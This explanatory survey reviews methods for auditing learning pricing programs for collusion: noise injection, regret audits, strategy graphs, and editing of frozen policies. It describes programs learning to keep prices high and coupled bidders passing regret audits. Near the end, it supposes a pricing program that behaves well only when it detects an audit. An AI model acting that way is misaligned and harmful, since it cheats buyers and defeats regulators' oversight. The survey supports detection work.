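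Courthoud then forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other program didn't react, since it couldn't detect the cut. But the program that had cut its price had learned to punish itself for doing so. It charged even less in the next few rounds, earning lower profits, before it returned to its usual price.

This seems irrational, because the program could have undercut its rival once and kept the lower price. Courthoud explains that, late in training, the program almost never tries this. When it picks a lower price at random, it earns more in that round, but its own pricing rule then leads to low-profit rounds, so it learns to treat the cut as unprofitable. To learn otherwise, it would have to pick the right price at random twice in a row. If it experiments in 1% of rounds, two experiments in a row start about once in 10,000 rounds.

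The programs meet Harrington's definition of collusion because a reward-and-punishment scheme keeps the price high, but neither program deters the other. When Courthoud froze one program's policy and retrained the other from scratch, the retrained program found a more profitable strategy. The high prices therefore depended on the program's earlier failure to find such a strategy, which makes them more like the estimation errors that Banchio and Mantegazza describe than a threat between rivals. An inspector who looked only at the programs' inputs would have missed either cause.

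A program's own log can help if it includes enough random experiments. Courthoud retrained a program using only the most recent result it had recorded for each price in each situation. If the two programs had settled on high prices, the retrained program chose more competitive ones, and if its rival had always charged the competitive price, it found no better strategy. But in the version where programs could see each other's prices, the retrained program's profits didn't clearly rise, so some of what it had learned was probably noise. Regret audits and deliberately added randomness are more systematic ways to use such experiments.

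A pricing program's inputs may matter more in markets where sellers change their prices at different times. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) tested two Q-learning programs that updated at random moments, and varied how often both updated together. Programs without memory colluded only if their updates often coincided, and the same was true of programs that saw the rival's average price since their own last update. Programs that saw the rival's current price colluded at almost any timing, so access to that price is a useful warning sign. None of the programs saw only its own last price, so the experiment doesn't show whether Courthoud's self-punishing programs would still collude under the same change in timing.

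## What experiments and access to the software can show

Deliberately changing one system's output at random can distinguish coupling from a common cause, even where a passive log can't. If station 1 in the petrol example had changed its price at random, station 2 would have responded only in the world where it follows station 1. A company can run this kind of experiment on its own system. Testing why prices are high requires more access, either to a record of how a program chose each price or to the program itself.

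### Adding noise to a system's own output

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for detecting feedback in a search engine. Suppose a model scores web pages each day for how newsworthy they are. The search engine features pages with high scores, people click on them more, and the clicks raise the next day's scores. A page's scores on consecutive days would be similar even without this loop, because a newsworthy page usually stays newsworthy overnight.

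To isolate the loop, the company adds a small random amount ν to each score before using it. Nothing else depends on ν, so if pages with a positive ν tend to have higher scores the next day, the change in today's scores must be the reason.

If raising a score by ν raises the next day's score by βν, then ordinary regression gives

estimate of β = covariance of the next day's score with ν / variance of ν

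standard error = *s* / (σ√*n*)

Here *s* is the natural standard deviation of the next day's scores, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and *n* is the number of pages.

Suppose *s* is 1, σ is 0.05 and the true β is 0.1. For a standard error of 0.05, √*n* must be 1/(0.05 × 0.05) = 400, so the company needs 160,000 independent cases. Even then, it has only about a 50% chance of a statistically significant result, because the true effect is two standard errors from zero.

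Doubling the noise cuts the number of cases needed to 40,000. Subtracting the part of the next day's score that today's score predicts has the same effect if that part accounts for three quarters of the variance. Wager and colleagues also fit curves and sudden jumps, such as one that might occur at the score where a page becomes featured. But the method can't detect feedback that raises every score equally, because it compares cases that received different noise.

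Wager and colleagues ran their pilot on a classifier from a working search engine, which engineers were about to connect more closely to other predictive systems. They took about 100,000 cases from historical logs and used half to fit the classifier. In the other half, they simulated feedback with roughly six rules that increased a feature of a case in the next period if that feature was already high and the classifier's score was positive.

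With a noise level of 0.1, the method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the previous prediction. This is good evidence that the statistics work on realistic data, but it doesn't show that the search engine had a harmful feedback loop.

### What the noise can miss

A positive β shows that a system affects its own later output through the world, but it doesn't identify what carries the effect, which could be readers, another team's model or another company's model. If a rival's output is public, the company can regress that output on the noise instead. A clear link would show that the rival responds, but not whether it learned to respond or follows a fixed rule.

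Slow loops are harder to find. If the effect of 0.1 is spread evenly over ten days, each day's effect is only 0.01, and detecting it from one day's noise takes 16 million cases instead of 160,000. Adding up ten days of noise reduces this to 1.6 million, but the analyst has to know roughly how long the delay is.

The formula also assumes that cases don't affect each other. A shop that reprices 10,000 products every day collects 160,000 cases in 16 days, but if customers switch between products, noise in one price changes the sales of another. A rival might also train a single model on all the products. That model would respond mainly to the average of the noise, which is close to zero because random increases and decreases cancel out, so the shop could find no effect even though the rival was learning from its prices.

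Giving the same noise to a whole product category or region would solve this problem, but each category or region would then count as only one case. A seller with one product and one price a day would need 438 years to collect 160,000 cases, so it would have to use much larger price changes.

### Recording the probability of each price

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that needs data from only one seller. In every round, the seller's program records the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew and the quantity it sold. The auditor uses this record to estimate the seller's swap regret:

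R = max over *m* of (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(m(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price in round *t*, and uₜ(p) is the profit that price *p* would have earned in that round if rivals' prices had stayed the same. The rule *m* assigns each price a replacement. A seller passes if its swap regret is small.

Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why ordinary regret, which compares a seller's results only with those from a single fixed price, is too weak a standard. Each buyer values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys whichever offers the better deal, or neither. Seller 1 has a unit cost of 0.10. It can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less, and charges them 0.30. It charges everyone else 0.66, which is also seller 2's price.

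The table gives seller 1's average profit per buyer, calculated from these assumptions.

| Seller 1's prices | From low-value buyers | From other buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.66 (actual) | 0.020 | 0.158 | 0.178 |
| 0.52 for everyone (best single price) | 0 | 0.177 | 0.177 |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.020 | 0.171 | 0.191 |
| 0.30 and 0.52 (best replacement) | 0.020 | 0.177 | 0.197 |

Seller 1 has no ordinary regret, because no single price would have earned more than the prices it charged. But it could have earned 0.019 more per buyer by replacing every price of 0.66 with 0.52, so its swap regret is 0.019. If neither seller could recognise low-value buyers and seller 2's unit cost were 0.20, their competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55.

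The auditor can estimate what the seller would have earned at 0.52 only if the seller sometimes charged that price. Suppose the program had a 5% chance of choosing it in every round. The auditor counts each sale at 0.52 as 20 sales, counts every round at another price as zero, and averages over all rounds. On average, this gives the sales per round the seller would have made by always charging 0.52.

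This weighting makes the estimates noisy, so the audit needs a lot of data. Suppose there are three possible prices, the program charges each at least 5% of the time, and the target for regret is 1% of the highest price. Hartline and colleagues' formula then requires about 467 million rounds for 95% confidence. A website that drew a new price for each of a million daily visitors would need 15 months, and a seller that drew one price a minute would need nearly 900 years.

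The figure comes from a worst-case guarantee, but the audit adds the same margin of error to its estimate. At that rate of experimentation, a seller with fewer than about 117 million rounds would fail the audit even if its estimated regret were zero. Setting prices at random more often would shorten the audit, but bad random prices add regret. Hartline and colleagues leave a test that needs less data to future work.

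The audit, like the tests of Japanese bidding records, can't distinguish a seller that fears punishment from one that misjudges its demand. Hartline and colleagues think both should fail, since either could have adopted a program that responds better to its market. They object to programs that minimise "policy regret", which accounts for how rivals would react to a change in strategy, because such programs can settle on collusive prices.

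### When the regulator doesn't know the seller's costs

A high price may simply reflect high costs. Hartline and colleagues' audit lets the regulator set a range of plausible costs and uses whichever cost in that range gives the seller the lowest regret.

Suppose seller 1 charges every buyer 0.66. At its true cost of 0.10, its regret is 0.019. If the regulator allows costs of up to 0.20, the estimated regret falls to 0.008, below the 1% target. If the regulator allows costs of up to 0.38, the estimate is zero, because 0.66 is the price that a competitive seller with a cost of 0.38 would choose against this rival. A seller that also charged some buyers 0.30 would find it harder to justify a cost of 0.38, since it would be selling to those buyers at a loss.

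*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* tested Q-learning sellers that had settled on high prices. Their estimated regret was high when the regulator's range of costs was narrow and accurate, but low when the range extended far above the true cost. A regulator would therefore have to investigate costs in each industry as well as run the statistical test.

The refined audit no longer requires a program to try every price. For prices the seller never charged, it assumes whatever sales figures, consistent with the data, would make the seller's regret highest. For example, if 40% of buyers bought at 0.50, and buyers never buy more when the price rises, then at most 40% would have bought at 0.55. A seller passes if its regret is low under that assumption. This helps sellers that have a good reason to avoid certain prices, but a seller that has tried very few may still be unable to prove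 that it is competing.

The refinement also suggests that an auditor who lacks the exact probabilities can estimate them from how often the program charged each price over a short period. This works if the program learns slowly, because its probabilities then change little during that period.

### How coupled bidders could pass

Xu and colleagues raise a different objection. They argue that the auction bidders whose random components are correlated can pass a regret audit, because honest bidders also make mistakes.

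In the basic example, a competitive bidder bids half of what the item is worth to it. Suppose each bidder also adds a random positive or negative amount to its bid. If these amounts are independent, the whole addition is a mistake. If both bidders add the same amount, say 0.10, each should raise its bid by 0.05 in response to the other's increase, so only half of its addition is a mistake.

Coupled bidders can therefore have less regret than independent ones. In one simulation, where the random part had a standard deviation of 0.10, swap regret was 0.0084 for independent bidders and about 0.0024 for bidders whose random parts had a correlation of 0.9. An audit lenient enough to pass the independent bidders would also pass the coupled ones.

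The argument depends on the unexplained variation in honest bids being error. If it reflected useful private information instead, honest bidders would have little regret, and a stricter audit could tell them apart from the coupled pair. Xu and colleagues prove that coupled bidders of this kind have some regret. They checked in simulations with different group sizes and noise levels that this regret never exceeds that of honest bidders with equally variable bids, but they didn't prove it in general.

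### Following every path through a frozen policy

With access to frozen policies, an auditor can find out what both programs would do in situations that never arose in the market. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use this information to draw a "strategy graph". Each point is a possible pair of prices from the last round, and an arrow leads from it to the pair the programs would charge next. In the standard market with 15 prices, the graph has 225 points. It shows what would follow any forced price cut, so the auditor doesn't have to test each one separately.

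Each point has exactly one outgoing arrow, so every path eventually reaches a price pair that repeats or a cycle of several pairs. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call this the attractor. They began with a version of the standard market with only three prices (competitive, middle and monopoly), and therefore nine points. The table shows three possible pairs of strategies.

| Last round's prices | Competition | Temporary punishment | Permanent punishment |
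|---|---|---|---|
| Both competitive | Both competitive | Both monopoly | Both competitive |
| Both monopoly | Both competitive | Both monopoly | Both monopoly |
| Any other pair | Both competitive | Both competitive | Both competitive |
| Bottleneck score | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Each price pair outside the attractor has a count of the pairs whose paths to the attractor pass through it, including itself. The bottleneck score is the largest of these counts. With temporary punishment, seven price pairs lead to a round of competitive prices before both sellers return to the monopoly price, so the competitive pair has a count of 8. Under competition, every pair leads straight to the attractor, so no count exceeds 1.

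Researchers have identified all 101 pairs of strategies that can form a Nash equilibrium in this small market, depending on how patient the sellers are. The average bottleneck score was 1.0 in the 28 equilibria that Eschenbaum and Meylahn classify as competitive, 5.3 in the 48 where both sellers charge the middle price, and 7.5 in the 25 where both charge the monopoly price.

In 27 of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, permanent punishment protects a higher price. Neither the higher price nor the punishment price leads to the other, so the graph splits into separate parts. The measure covers only the largest part, which looks competitive.

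Eschenbaum and Meylahn next trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs with 15 prices and different discount factors. The correlation between the bottleneck score and the collusion index was 0.67. The index also tended to be higher when fewer points led directly to the attractor (a correlation of −0.67) and when the average path to it was longer (0.57). Permanent punishment was rare among these programs, so the blind spot is less serious for Q-learning than the equilibria suggest.

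An auditor can calculate these measures without knowing demand, costs or even which prices are high. They are useful for choosing which programs to investigate, but a correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the index unexplained. There is also no established threshold for calling a program suspicious.

The bottleneck score can be almost unrelated to the index when programs meet new rivals. Eschenbaum and Meylahn matched 500 pairs of programs that had trained separately, and most priced competitively. Among these pairs, the correlation between the score and the index was 0.06. The average score was still 89 out of a possible 224, because the programs kept the bottlenecks they had developed with their old partners.

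### Whether a return to high prices means deterrence

A bottleneck also doesn't prove that punishment keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* examined 1,024 frozen pairs of Q-learning programs in the standard market. After a forced price cut, 98% of the pairs returned to their usual prices. But in 89% of the pairs, all 225 starting points led to the same attractor, so prices would have returned after any disturbance.

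When the researchers forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other usually cut its price, as it did after being undercut. The researchers also tested untrained programs, whose tables they filled with random numbers. These returned exactly to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained programs. A return to the old prices is therefore weak evidence of a learned punishment, although the trained programs returned faster.

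The response to a price increase isn't decisive either, since a strategy can punish any departure from the usual prices. A better test is whether a program could profit by departing from them. The researchers held each rival's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable plan against it, allowing price changes in any number of rounds. A single price cut followed by a return to the old rule lost money in 92% of pairs, but the best plan raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

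This is much larger than the 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues reported. The researchers interpret that figure as the gain from changing one price and then returning to the old rule. Differences in training explain some of the gap, but in five pairs trained with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4%.

If the researchers are right about the two calculations, the learned punishments deter a single price cut but not a well-planned series of them. High prices would then last partly because neither program learns to make such a series. This would considerably weaken the reward-and-punishment explanation, though punishment would still help discourage the simplest cuts.

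### Adding prices to the graph

An auditor who knows which prices are high can look for high-price attractors directly. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe an audit by Zhou (2026) that classifies attractors by price level and by how many situations lead to them. Zhou also combines the graph with tests of the price record and studies ways to remove the high-price attractors.

An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), proposes a similar score. The score measures how far each attractor's average price lies between the competitive and monopoly prices, and gives more weight to attractors reached from more situations.

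This would reveal the high price in the permanent-punishment example, but might give it too little weight. Only one of the nine price pairs leads to the monopoly attractor, so that attractor gets a weight of one ninth. Yet sellers who are already charging the monopoly price will keep charging it until something disturbs them. An auditor should therefore also check which attractor the market is in.

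Another anonymous disclosure, *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), describes how to edit the programs. Wherever a program would charge a price that belongs to a high-price attractor, the editor replaces that price with the program's best one-round reply. The editor then redraws the graph and repeats the process until no high-price attractor remains. If the programs keep learning afterwards, they could develop a new high-price attractor.

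### The limits of access

Drawing a graph requires both sellers' policies, which may belong to different companies and vendors. The number of situations also grows quickly with the length of the programs' memory, and a three-round memory would give the standard market more than 11 million. An auditor could test a sample, but might miss the few responses that matter. Programs that randomise or keep learning don't fit a fixed graph with one arrow from each point.

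The auditor must also confirm that the frozen policy is the one the seller uses. Hartline and colleagues prefer data from the live market for this reason, citing the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars' software reduced emissions during official tests. A pricing program could similarly behave well only when it detects an audit.

| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
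| Injected noise | Control of one system's output | An effect on later outputs | Who closed the loop; slow loops; effects between cases |
| Regret audit | One seller's price probabilities and sales, and a range for its costs | Prices the seller could profitably have replaced | Why prices are high; overstated costs; some coupled bidders |
| Strategy graph without prices | Both sellers' frozen policies | Bottlenecks typical of temporary punishment | Permanent punishment; later learning |
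| Strategy graph with prices | Frozen policies and benchmark prices | High-price attractors | Whether the market will reach them; later learning |
| Best plan against a frozen rival | Frozen policies, demand and costs | Whether undercutting would pay | Whether a real seller would find the plan |

Researchers could learn more by combining injected noise with a frozen policy, much as in the field test suggested for recommenders. They could add random changes to seller A's price, first with seller B's policy frozen and then with B's learning switched on. If B responds differently once it can learn, and the difference disappears when the researchers restore B's original policy and freeze it again, B's continued learning is the likely cause.
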